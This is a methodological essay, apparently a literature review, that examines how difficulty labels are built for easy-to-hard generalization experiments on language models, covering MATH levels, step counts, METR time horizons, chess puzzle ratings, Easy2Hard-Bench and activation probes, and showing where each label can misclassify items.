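Sun and colleagues relied on the five difficulty levels of the MATH dataset. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected its 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions and took the levels from Art of Problem Solving, a company that teaches competition mathematics. Within each subject, the problems people find easiest are level 1 and the hardest are level 5. The first few problems of the AMC 8, a middle-school contest, are often level 1, and AIME problems are level 5.

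Art of Problem Solving (2025) later complained that the MATH dataset appeared to come entirely from Alcumus, its online practice system, and the hosting site Hugging Face had removed the dataset by mid-January 2025, according to UK Government BEIS's *MATH*. If the complaint is right, the dataset's difficulty levels probably came from Alcumus too. Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain how the company set them. It may have used staff judgment, students' results or both, but either way the levels describe difficulty for people. Language models are unlikely to have played any part, since the best one they tested in 2021 solved only 7% of the problems.

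The levels are relative to the subject, so a level 4 problem in prealgebra can be easier than a level 3 problem in precalculus. A split between levels 3 and 4 therefore puts some fairly elementary problems in the hard set and some advanced ones in the easy set. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave each of six university students 20 random problems. Scores ranged from 8, for a student who disliked mathematics, to 18, for a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This confirms that the problems are hard for many people, but a sample of 20 is too small to check the levels.

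### Training on levels 1 to 3

Sun and colleagues trained versions of Llemma, an open mathematics model, on problems at difficulty levels 1 to 3 and tested them on 500 problems, about 260 of them at levels 4 and 5. They used solutions written by GPT-4 or ChatGPT in place of human ones. Here, generators are models that write solutions, and evaluators are models that grade them.

The easy-trained generators did nearly as well as the hard-trained ones. With GPT-4's solutions, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 12.2% of the hard problems after training on easy ones and 13.0% after training on hard ones. With ChatGPT's solutions, the figures were 14.9% and 15.3%. These are differences of one or two problems. Training on all levels gave lower scores than either, 9.9% with GPT-4's solutions and 13.7% with ChatGPT's, which suggests that differences of a few points are mostly chance. The paper gives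 no zero-shot score on the hard problems, so the SGR can't be computed. But these problems were clearly hard for the model, unlike the eighth-grade science questions.

The evaluators also learned only from easy problems. In one method, a generator wrote many solutions to a problem, the evaluator scored each one, and the answer whose solutions had the highest total score was chosen. This beat a simple majority vote, by a wider margin on hard problems than on easy ones. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on the full test. Sun and colleagues conclude that evaluators carry over to hard problems better than generators do. That may be right, but a majority vote already gets many easy problems right, which leaves less room for an evaluator to improve on it.

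They then used the evaluators to train generators by reinforcement learning. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4's solutions to easy problems.

| Further training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Easy problems, marked by the answer key | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| Hard problems, marked by the answer key | 34.0% | 9.2% |
| All problems, with the evaluator and a key for easy ones only | 45.4% | 14.9% |

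The method in the last row needs no answers to hard problems during training and has the best scores, but it gains 17 points on easy problems and under 3 on hard ones. The gain is even more concentrated on easy problems for the model trained on ChatGPT's solutions, whose overall accuracy rose from 28.8% to 34.0%. Of the 26 additional problems it solved, about 23 were easy and 3 were hard. Sun and colleagues also chose when to stop training by accuracy on a validation set covering all five levels, so they did use answers to hard problems to a small extent.

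Training on hard problems with correct answers made the model worse at them, perhaps because it solved so few that it rarely received a reward. The ceiling in this experiment (9.2) is therefore below the floor (12.2), and the SGR for easy training would be (14.1 − 12.2)/(9.2 − 12.2), or −63%, even though easy training helped. Sun and colleagues reported scores instead of such a ratio because easy-trained models sometimes beat models trained on every level.

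A similar pattern appeared in programming, where the difficulty labels come from the kind of problem: introductory, interview or competition. A 34-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and an evaluator trained on introductory problems picked the best one. The chosen programs solved 10.7% of the interview problems, compared with 6.0% when the model wrote a single program by always choosing its most probable next token. On the 100 competition problems, the number solved rose from one to three.

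## Step counts, solve times and human success rates

School grades and expert ratings are people's opinions about difficulty. Researchers can instead count the steps in a problem's solution, time people while they solve it, or record how many of them get it right. None of this requires running a model, but the resulting labels can still put items in the wrong part of a dataset.

### Counting the steps in a written solution

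Hase and colleagues measured the difficulty of each GSM8K problem by the number of steps in its human-written solution. For StrategyQA, they used the number of facts a solver has to combine. For example, working out whether Aristotle used a laptop requires two facts, roughly when Aristotle lived and when laptops were invented. The count doesn't reflect how well known the facts are, so a question that needs two obscure facts is rated easier than one that needs four familiar ones.

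It is also unclear what counts as a step in arithmetic. Hase and colleagues give an example of a problem with eight reasoning steps, which asks how much a man pays in a year for a driving service. The model's printed solution contains only five calculations, and its other sentences repeat facts from the question, such as the price per mile. If the human solution looks similar, several of the eight steps involve no calculation.

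The step count also depends on which solution the annotator wrote. Suppose Ana earns $15 an hour and Ben earns $11. Both work 6 hours on Monday, 8 on Tuesday and 7 on Wednesday. How much more does Ana earn than Ben over the three days? The table shows three correct solutions and the difficulty label each would give the problem under Hase and colleagues' cutoffs (2–3 steps for easy, 4–5 for medium, 6–11 for hard).

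| Approach | Calculations | Steps | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find each day's pay | 15 × 6 = 90; 15 × 8 = 120; 15 × 7 = 105; 90 + 120 + 105 = 315; 11 × 6 = 66; 11 × 8 = 88; 11 × 7 = 77; 66 + 88 + 77 = 231; 315 − 231 = 84 | 9 | Hard |
| Add up the hours first | 6 + 8 + 7 = 21; 15 × 21 = 315; 11 × 21 = 231; 315 − 231 = 84 | 4 | Medium |
| Add up the hours and subtract the wages | 6 + 8 + 7 = 21; 15 − 11 = 4; 4 × 21 = 84 | 3 | Easy |

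The problem is easy for a model that uses the shortcut, regardless of its difficulty label. Annotators could agree to count the steps in the shortest solution, but they may not know which solution is shortest, and a person who misses the shortcut still has to do nine calculations.

Mistakes like this can make training on easy problems look more effective than it is. If the labels were completely random, the "easy" and "hard" training sets would contain the same mix of problems and train a model equally well, so the SGR would be around 100%. Labels that are only partly wrong also move the SGR toward 100%, but by less.

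### Problems built to an exact depth

Researchers who generate problems with software can set the number of steps themselves. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) used generated problems to test whether models learn better when training problems are ordered by difficulty, and found no consistent benefit over random order. They trained the models only on the lower difficulty levels and tested them on higher ones, so the study is also an easy-to-hard experiment.

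Its "linear depth" problems are chains in which each additional sentence links a new person to the one before and adds a step. In one example, Joshua has 15 meters of rope, receives 14 more from Chris, and then has 5 meters more than Alex. Finding how much rope Alex has takes two steps, 15 + 14 = 29 and 29 − 5 = 24.

The "part-whole" problems list what several people own and ask for the total. Even here, the step count depends on the solution. Adding five numbers takes one step if the solver adds them all at once, and four if the solver adds them one at a time. Mordig and colleagues point this out and measure difficulty by the number of quantities instead.

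The study also includes logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. It uses the number of characters as the measure of difficulty. Three characters allow 8 combinations of knights and knaves and ten allow 1,024, but the number of characters does not determine how many steps a solution takes, because a solver can often rule out many combinations at once.

The models were trained on linear-depth problems with one to five steps and tested on problems with up to 18. The table shows the accuracy of four small models before and after reinforcement learning in which the training problems came in random order.

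| Model | 5 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps | 11–18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39% → 90% | 16% → 87% | 5% → 60% | 3% → 27% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75% → 98% | 70% → 98% | 62% → 94% | 44% → 87% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 66% → 80% | 59% → 81% | 33% → 53% | 20% → 28% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98% → 98% | 94% → 95% | 83% → 88% | 69% → 75% |

All four models improved on problems more than twice as deep as any they had trained on. The last column covers about a thousand test problems, 128 at each depth, so even the smallest gain there is probably not due to the choice of problems. Some of the gain for Llama-3.2-1B may come from learning the answer format, which it often got wrong before training.

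Part-whole training used problems with 2 to 10 quantities. On problems with 16 to 19 quantities, Llama-3.2-3B improved from 10% to 87%, but Qwen3-0.6B improved only from 51% to 59%.

When Mordig and colleagues trained models to imitate written solutions instead of using reinforcement learning, the models sometimes did worse on large part-whole problems and logic puzzles than with no training. The same easy problems, with the same labels, could therefore help or harm performance on hard ones, depending on the training method.

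The study did not train a comparison copy on deep problems (11 to 18 steps), so SGR can't be calculated. Llama-3.2-3B's 87% is a large improvement, but nobody knows how much better it would have done after training on those problems.

A model that knows the underlying rules but occasionally slips will do worse on longer problems. If it gets each step right with probability s, independently of the others, it gets a d-step problem right with probability s^d. Mordig and colleagues take the lower accuracy on deep problems as a sign that models struggle to learn the rules, but occasional slips could also produce it.

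If the error rate per step were constant, Llama-3.2-3B's 98% accuracy at five steps would lead to 96% at ten steps and an average of about 94% for 11 to 18. It scored 94% and 87%, which isn't far off. Llama-3.2-1B's 90% at five steps would lead to 81% and 74%, but it scored 60% and 27%. The smaller model must make more mistakes per step on longer problems, so occasional slips don't explain its results. This comparison is possible only because the depth labels are exact.

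Even an exact depth label can also measure text length, because these problems get longer with each step. Mordig and colleagues did not separate the effects of depth and length. A model might fail a deep problem because it loses its place in a long text.

### Planning problems of increasing size

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller easy-to-hard experiment on planning. Each problem lists the steps of a task, how long each takes, and which must come before others. The model has to find the shortest possible total time, assuming any number of steps can happen at once.

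In an example about mowing a lawn, getting the mower out takes 5 minutes. Checking the gas (5 minutes) and checking the parts (15 minutes) can then happen at the same time, followed by starting the mower (5 minutes) and mowing (60 minutes). Only the slower check affects the total, which is 5 + 15 + 5 + 60 = 85 minutes.

Lin and colleagues measured difficulty by adding the number of steps to the number of ordering constraints. They trained Qwen models on 802 problems with a total of 14 or less and tested them on problems of all sizes. Every training method improved performance on the larger plans except training on final answers without reasoning. Reinforcement learning worked best. Accuracy still fell as the plans got larger.

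This measure adds steps and constraints, so it reflects a plan's size rather than its depth. Seven steps in a row have six constraints between them, for a total of 13, and the solver only has to add up seven durations. A plan with one opening step, four steps that can happen at once, and one final step has eight constraints, for a total of 14. It is only three steps deep, but the solver has to compare four paths. The two plans have almost the same difficulty label, although they test different skills. The experiment therefore shows that models can generalize to larger plans, which are not always deeper.

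### How long people take

Hase and colleagues list the time people need as one thing that can make a problem hard, but none of their four datasets records it. The best-known data of this kind come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times people on tasks and compares these times with the success of AI models on the same tasks.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. Each model attempts every task about eight times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human completion time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%. One way to write such a curve is

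P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 0.7, the model succeeds on 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

METR's model is close to the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. METR gets the difficulty from people, whereas Kordi and colleagues estimated difficulty from the successes of language models. If language models succeeded as often on tasks that take people a long time as on quick ones, b would be close to zero.

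METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In August 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still listed this as the current version. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. An estimated time is closer to an expert rating than to a measured solve time, and the estimates cover most of the tasks an experimenter would want in the hard set.

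The long tasks also matter more as models improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. The larger task set lowered the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimated time horizon, which is still a wide margin. Results for strong models also depend increasingly on how METR analyzes the data. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one modeling mistake lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less.

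Timing people on long tasks is difficult because they may give up. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports that METR gives little weight to its data on human success rates, because participants had too little incentive to complete long tasks. Dropouts can also distort solve times. If two people finish a task in 6 hours and two others give up after 10, the average for those who finished is 6 hours, which understates how long the task would take the whole group.

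METR measures how well existing models do on quick and slow tasks. It doesn't train the models, so its results don't show whether training on the quick tasks would improve performance on the slow ones. An experimenter could use the tasks to test this, but only 31 of them are long. Suppose 15 of those go into the hard training set and 16 into the test set. If the untrained copy solves 4 of the 16 and the hard-trained copy solves 9, one more success for the easy-trained copy raises the SGR by 20 percentage points. Repeating each task eight times would reduce the effect of luck within a task, but the test set would still contain only 16 tasks.

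Slow tasks are also not always hard to supervise. Renaming two thousand files by hand may take a day but requires no skill. Finding the cause of a software fault may take a week, while confirming the repair takes a few minutes. Solve time is a sensible label if people write the correct answers, but checking time matters more if they only judge a model's answers.

### Chess puzzles above a rating of 2000

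On the chess site Lichess, large numbers of people attempt the same puzzles, and the site treats each attempt as a game between the player and the puzzle. A player who solves a puzzle gains rating points and the puzzle loses some. After a failure, the reverse happens. In the Elo system, the standard way of calculating chess ratings, the player's chance of success is

P(solve) = 1 / (1 + 10^((puzzle rating − player rating) / 400))

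A player rated 1200 has a 50% chance of solving a puzzle rated 1200, a 9% chance if the puzzle is rated 1600, and a 1% chance if it is rated 2000. This is the Rasch model again, in different units. (Lichess uses a refinement called Glicko-2, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is.)

Burns and colleagues used these ratings in an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained models of several sizes from the GPT-4 family on easy puzzles and tested them on puzzles rated above 2000. They tried six upper limits for "easy", from 800 to 1300. Each training set had 50,000 puzzles, except at the lowest limit, where only 25,000 were available. For comparison, they also trained models on hard puzzles and on puzzles of every rating.

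On a test set of mixed difficulty, the easy-trained models generally beat the untrained ones. The improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, well beyond the training range. But on the hard set, the easy-trained models did about as well as the untrained ones or slightly worse, so the numerator of the SGR was zero or negative.

The models were a strong baseline even before training on easy puzzles, because the chess games in their pretraining data were all between players rated 1800 or higher. Burns and colleagues observed that after this training, the models did better on easy puzzles but worse on the hardest ones. This may be because the easy puzzles made the models play less like strong players, but the experiment didn't test this.

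The label also doesn't quite fit the task, because a puzzle's rating reflects the whole sequence of moves a person has to find, and the models only had to find the first. Some puzzles rated above 2000 probably have an obvious first move and a difficult continuation, so part of the hard set may have been easy for the models.

### Language tasks without human results

Burns and colleagues had no human results for their language tasks, so they derived the difficulty labels from models. They trained models of increasing size and checked which ones answered each held-out item correctly. An item's difficulty is the smallest model size at and above which every model answers it correctly. If the smallest of four models gets an item right, the second gets it wrong, and the two largest get it right, the difficulty is the size of the third model.

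They then trained models on a fixed number of items up to a chosen difficulty and tested them on the full range of difficulties. Allowing harder training items generally improved accuracy, but for small models, accuracy rose at first and then fell, usually once the training set included items beyond the model's own size.

The fall results partly from the labels. If an item's difficulty is above a model's size, by definition a model of that size or larger got it wrong. Burns and colleagues treat the answers as entirely correct, but items that large models fail will include a disproportionate number of wrong answer keys, which could also harm training. The test set doesn't have this circularity, because they left it unfiltered and so did not lower the models' starting scores.

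Burns and colleagues also tried measuring difficulty by repeatedly asking GPT-4 which of two questions was easier and converting its answers into Elo scores. Models trained on the easiest 30% or 50% of questions did well in preliminary tests. But the scores tended to be higher for longer questions, which can be easier because they provide more context. Burns and colleagues caution that noise in the scores might have made generalization look better, as one would expect if the "easy" set contained many hard questions.

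### How Easy2Hard-Bench gets its labels

*Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives every problem in six datasets a difficulty score between 0 and 1, a finer measure than the broad categories of earlier easy-to-hard studies. The scores are based on human results for three of the datasets and on language models' results for the other three.

| Dataset | Problems | Solvers | Data behind the label |
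|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 3,975 | People | Share of contestants who solved the problem |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 7,663 | People | Accepted and rejected programs, with contestants' ratings |
| Lichess (chess puzzles) | 76,763 | People | Puzzle ratings |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | Language models | Right and wrong answers |
| ARC | 1,172 | Language models | Right and wrong answers |
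| Winogrande (common sense) | 1,267 | Language models | Right and wrong answers |

The mathematics problems come from American school contests of very different levels, so a success rate means little unless the contestants' ability is known. For example, if every contestant has ability 0 on the Rasch scale in one contest and 3 in another, a problem that 30% of contestants solve has a difficulty of about 0.8 in the first contest and 3.8 in the second. Ding and colleagues put the contests on one scale using the difficulty levels that the Art of Problem Solving wiki assigns to them, and assumed that contestants at each level are equally able from year to year. The difficulty labels therefore depend on expert judgment as well as success rates.

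Contestants and models don't always get the same version of a problem. Some of the contests are multiple-choice, and Ding and colleagues removed the answer options before giving the problems to models. A contestant may have solved a problem by eliminating wrong options, which a model can't do without the options. For such a problem, the label understates the difficulty of the version given to the model.

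For Codeforces, Ding and colleagues treated each attempt as a game between a contestant and a problem, as Lichess does with its puzzles. They kept only problems that someone had solved in Python, which may have excluded some of the hardest. For chess, they used Lichess's puzzle ratings but kept only puzzles with a one-move answer. This removes the mismatch in Burns and colleagues' experiment, where people had to find several moves and the models only one.

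No human results were available for GSM8K, ARC and Winogrande, so Ding and colleagues used the public leaderboard that Kordi and colleagues later used. They searched for a subset of its models whose average accuracy ranked the questions as people did. The human rankings came from a survey in which students chose the harder question in each pair they saw. The survey covered 100 pairs from each dataset, and at least five people judged each pair.

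The students didn't have to solve the questions, so these labels contain no human success rates. They measure the performance of models that were chosen to match people's opinions. If the tested model resembles those models, the circularity remains.

Ding and colleagues also cite their labels' agreement with the survey as evidence that the labels capture human difficulty. They describe only one survey, so they appear to have used the same answers to select the models and to test the result. With more than 5,000 models to choose from and only 100 pairs to match, a search can find a group that agrees with the survey partly by luck. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found this problem, known as double dipping, in brain research. A second survey with new pairs would show how much of the agreement is real.

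### Success rates from solvers who are not being tested

Human success rates and model pass rates both record performance, and researchers can convert either into difficulty scores with the same formulas. Scores based on human success rates are less circular because they come from people, while the experiments test models.

A puzzle may have a high difficulty rating because its first few players were unlucky. The tested model has not attempted the puzzle yet, so the players' bad luck doesn't artificially lower the model's zero-shot score. The rating also doesn't single out the model's particular weaknesses, except those that people happen to share.

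Human labels can still put problems with wrong answer keys in the hard set, because contestants get no credit for correctly solving a problem whose official key is wrong. Researchers can also introduce errors when they copy problems into a dataset, for example with text-recognition software, which Ding and colleagues used for some of the mathematics problems. These errors can make a model fail, but they happen too late to affect the contestants' success rate, so they should be spread more evenly across easy and hard problems.

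Human success rates are independent of models only if people work without AI. Ding and colleagues gathered their data in spring 2024, mostly from contests held since 2000. If many players and programmers now use AI models online, newer success rates will partly measure the models' abilities, and difficulty labels based on them will again be partly circular.

A success rate also describes a particular group of people, who may not be the ones supervising the model. By the Elo formula, an annotator rated 1200 would solve about 1% of puzzles rated 2000, while one rated 2400 would solve 91%. These puzzles are a good stand-in for problems beyond human supervision when the weaker annotator is the supervisor, but the stronger one could label them.

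## How far the measures of difficulty agree

If school grades, step counts and model failures all put the same items in the hard set, an experimenter could use whichever label was easiest to obtain. Researchers usually measure how far two labels agree with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the labels put the items in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

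The hard sets from two difficulty labels can differ a lot even when the labels are fairly well correlated. The figures in the table hold if both labels follow a bell curve and each hard set is the hardest 30% of items under its label.

| Rank correlation | Share of one hard set that is also in the other |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 34% |
| 0.34 | 45% |
| 0.56 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 71% |

Hase and colleagues found fairly low correlations even among their own measures, and concluded that these disagree about which data is hardest. Yet Llama-2-70b's accuracy fell as difficulty rose on every measure except answer length in MMLU. The two findings are compatible. If two measures each have a correlation of 0.4 with how hard a question is for the model, and have nothing else in common, the correlation between them is only about 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4), but accuracy averaged over hundreds of questions would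 still fall visibly as either measure rose.

### Grades, lengths and step counts against thousands of models

Kordi and colleagues compared their Rasch difficulties with the other labels available for each dataset. Most correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3. The table gives the highest and several of the negative ones. It includes two small datasets that they left out of their main results, IFEval (following instructions) and GPQA-Extended (graduate-level science).

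| Dataset | Label | Rank correlation with model-derived difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer length | 0.56 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| BBH | Question length | 0.42 |
| MATH | Reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR | Answer length | −0.13 |
| IFEval | Answer length | −0.14 |
| GPQA-Extended | Answer length | −0.17 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer length | −0.28 |

The correlation with answer length probably changes sign between datasets because answer length measures different things in them. In the mathematics datasets, the answer seems to include the worked solution, and a long solution often means more work. In a multiple-choice test, the answer is just the correct option, and an unusually long, careful option may be easier to recognize as correct. The two MATH figures are harder to reconcile, since both measures should come from the same written solutions. MATH solutions are free-form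 text with no agreed division into steps, so the step count may be inaccurate.

The low correlations show that these labels are poor proxies for how difficult a task is for models. Kordi and colleagues go further and conclude that what makes a task difficult for language models differs from what people consider hard. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because none of the labels records how people performed. Lengths and step counts describe a text, and a school grade partly reflects when a topic is taught, so the labels may be poor proxies for difficulty to people as well.

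The measures disagree on some individual questions. One high-school question in the hardest tenth of MMLU-Pro asks how many voters a pollster must sample for a margin of error of at most 2.5%. The standard formula gives 1,536.64, so the pollster needs 1,537 people, but 1,536 is also among the ten options. A model could use the right method and still choose the wrong answer by rounding down. In ARC, a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when it is pushed forward is in the hardest tenth, while an eighth-grade question about dams is in the easiest.

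Large models might also fail a third-grade question because its answer key is wrong. Kordi and colleagues checked samples from the hardest bins by hand and found no systematic mislabeling. In GSM8K they found five wrong keys, less than 4% of the bin, far too few to explain the low correlations.

### "Human" ratings that came from GPT-4o

In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 35 language models attempt 2,000 mathematics problems from the DeepMath dataset and fitted a Rasch model to the results. DeepMath gives each problem a difficulty level, and the correlation between these levels and the Rasch difficulties was 0.34. This means that when two problems have different levels, the one with the higher level is also harder for the models a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models' plain error rate correlated equally well with the levels (0.34), while difficulties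 fitted to 11 Qwen models alone correlated less well (0.28).

GPT-4o assigned the difficulty levels, although Li and colleagues describe them as human-rated. In *DeepMath-103K*, which introduced the dataset, He, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the rating guidelines of Art of Problem Solving, asked it to rate each problem six times, and averaged the ratings. GPT-4o is also one of the 35 models that solved the problems, so the 0.34 measures how far its ratings agree with the success of a group that includes it.

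GPT-4o's difficulty ratings may be a weak substitute for human results. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared models' estimates of difficulty with real students' results and found correlations of only 0.44 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for the newer GPT-5. The models' estimates agreed more with one another than with the students' results. The study did not test the DeepMath ratings, so how well they match human results is unknown.

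The choice of problems also affects how far the measures agree. About 95,000 of the 103,000 DeepMath problems are at level 5 or above, and the dataset's levels run from 3 to 9. He et al. also kept only problems for which several solutions by the model DeepSeek-R1 agreed on the answer, which must have removed many problems that strong models find hard. The best of the 35 models, QwQ-32B, solved 95% of the 2,000 DeepMath problems that Li et al. used.

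Even when the models' accuracy was averaged over the problems at each level, its correlation with level was only −0.52. Averaging should remove most of the differences between individual problems, so the correlation would be close to −1 if the levels tracked difficulty for models, unless some levels contained very few problems.

Li and colleagues argue that the Rasch fit improves on the error rate. Their example is two problems that were each solved by 13 of the 35 models but have Rasch difficulties of 0.60 and 0.78. But when every model attempts every problem, a Rasch fit gives problems with equal totals the same difficulty. The difference in their example probably comes from the 400 simulated solvers the team added to the table.

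### Reading difficulty from a model's activations

Researchers have also tested whether a model's internal activations contain information about difficulty. They record the activations after the model has read a problem but before it answers, then train a probe on them to predict the problem's difficulty label. The correlation between predicted and actual labels on held-out problems measures how easily the label can be read from the activations, but doesn't directly measure whether two difficulty labels agree.

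Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained such probes on up to 60 models, using 500 problems from each of three parts of Easy2Hard-Bench. The best probe reached 0.88 on contest mathematics and 0.81 on programming contests, whose labels are based on human results. On GSM8K, where the labels come from language models, the best probe reached 0.58. They conclude that models represent human difficulty better than model-derived difficulty.

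In this comparison, the problems differ as well as the labels. The contest problems come from competitions of very different levels, so a probe can do well just by recognizing the kind of competition. GSM8K contains only grade-school word problems, which offer fewer such clues. Its labels are also not purely model-derived, because Ding and colleagues chose the labelling models to match a survey of students.

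The same objection applies to Lugoloobi and Russell's reinforcement learning experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,890 competition problems, which raised its accuracy on a separate test from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%, and fitted new probes after every training step. The contest-mathematics probes held steady or improved, while the GSM8K probes got worse by up to 50% in the early and middle layers. They take this as a sign that human labels capture something stable and that model-derived labels become misaligned as models improve. But the training problems resembled the contest problems much more than the GSM8K problems, which could produce the same pattern whatever the source of the labels. The detailed comparison also uses only a single training run of one small model.

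A follow-up, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), removed the difference between datasets by using the same contest problems for both labels. It also replaced the leaderboard labels with each model's own success rate. It tested two Qwen models and GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with low, medium and high reasoning settings. The baseline predicted each label from the words in the problem, without using the model's activations.

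| Model | Human difficulty: probe | Human difficulty: words only | Own success rate: probe | Own success rate: words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The probe again predicts human difficulty better than the model's own success rate, so the earlier result was not entirely due to the choice of datasets. But most of this advantage is already present when the predictions use only the wording of the problems. The probe improves on those predictions by 0.09 to 0.15 for human difficulty and by 0.15 to 0.19 for the model's success rate. The smaller gain for human difficulty may partly reflect that scores near the top of the scale are harder to improve, but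 these figures give little reason to think that models encode what people find hard especially well.

The correlation between human difficulty and the difficulty that the probe predicted for GPT-OSS-20B also fell as the model reasoned for longer, from about 0.65 at the low reasoning setting to 0.45 at the high one. The model still wrote longer answers to problems that people find hard, including problems it could solve reliably.

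*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that a probe can sort problems by difficulty, but it uses the DeepMath levels, which GPT-4o assigned. The probe therefore learned to predict GPT-4o's ratings, so the result provides no independent evidence about human difficulty.

### Narrow ranges and noisy labels

Two labels that agree well over a wide range of problems can appear almost unrelated when the problems are all of similar difficulty. Suppose their correlation is r over the wide range, and an experimenter keeps a subset in which one label varies only a fraction u as much as before. If the labels follow bell curves, their ordinary (linear) correlation in the subset is

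r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Rank correlations behave similarly. A correlation of 0.7 falls to 0.44 if the spread is halved, and to 0.28 if only 30% of it remains. This affects several of the published figures. Kordi and colleagues used ARC questions that two simple programs had both answered incorrectly, and MATH problems from Level 5 only, so they couldn't compare the five MATH levels with model difficulty.

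Errors in the labels lower the correlation further:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two labels. A label's reliability is the correlation it would have with a fresh measurement of itself. If the correlation in a narrow subset is 0.44 and the labels' reliabilities are 0.6 and 1, the observed correlation is 0.34. The DeepMath result is therefore compatible with a correlation of 0.7 over a wider range of problems, though nobody has measured the spread and reliability needed to check this.

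Noise can't explain every low correlation. Question length has no measurement error, so if it barely correlates with model difficulty on a varied set of items, it is a poor measure of that difficulty. Difficulty estimates from thousands of models also change very little when the models are resampled. Human ratings are more likely to be noisy, and they are often coarse. A label with two values, such as high school and college, can't exceed a rank correlation of 0.87 with a finely graded one, even if it separates the easier half from the harder half perfectly.

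In the probe study, Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated success rates from 50 attempts per problem for the Qwen models but only five for GPT-OSS-20B, and estimates from fewer attempts are less reliable. If true success rates are evenly spread between 0 and 1, estimates from n attempts have a reliability of n/(n + 2), which is 0.96 for 50 attempts and 0.71 for five. A probe that scored 0.64 with 50 attempts would then score about 0.55 with five. The smaller number of attempts could therefore account for the whole difference in probe scores between the Qwen models and GPT-OSS-20B at its low setting.

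The number of attempts doesn't directly explain the fall from 0.58 to 0.40 between the low and high settings, because both used five. But noise may still contribute if longer reasoning brings many problems close to a 100% success rate. Five attempts often give the same result for a problem that the model solves 98% of the time and one that it solves 90% of the time, since the chance of five successes in a row is 90% for the first and 59% for the second.

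Comparing whole tasks reduces the noise from individual items. *HUME* (2025), which compares people with models on text tasks in several languages, found a correlation of 0.52 between their scores. The correlation is based on only 19 combinations of task and language, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. It is also weak evidence about whether people and models struggle with the same items within a task.

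### Do human labels miss something, or do model labels?

Kordi and colleagues say the correlations are low because human labels fail to capture what is hard for models. The model-derived labels may also reflect weaknesses peculiar to the models on the leaderboard at the time. Even if neither explanation is right, narrow ranges of difficulty and poor proxies for it could produce low correlations.

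*The Shared Word* (2026) gave Dutch word puzzles to people and models, and grouped the puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, an open model, solved 18% of the puzzles with no correct judgments and 47% of those with three, with steady increases in between. So human difficulty predicts model difficulty to some extent. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles with no correct human judgments. The team inspected these puzzles and found no single cause for the gap. Three judgments make a noisy label, so another group of people might solve some of the 43, but probably not most of them.

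The contest problems show a similar pattern. At the low reasoning setting, the correlation is about 0.65, well above most of the correlations Kordi and colleagues reported for grades and lengths. It may overstate the real agreement because it uses the probe's predictions instead of the model's actual results, and the wide range of contests also raises it. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that human and model difficulty are largely unrelated. More likely, they overlap substantially when people and models have similar abilities, and less as models surpass people.

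The evidence that model labels reflect one generation of models is weaker. The labels of Kordi and colleagues held for newer Qwen3 models, so they can't reflect only quirks of the older ones. But the team tested versions of Qwen3 built to answer without extended reasoning and limited each answer to 256 tokens, so the result doesn't show whether the order of difficulty would hold for a model that reasons at length. The results for GPT-OSS-20B suggest that it might not, because that model's match with human difficulty weakened when only the amount of reasoning changed.

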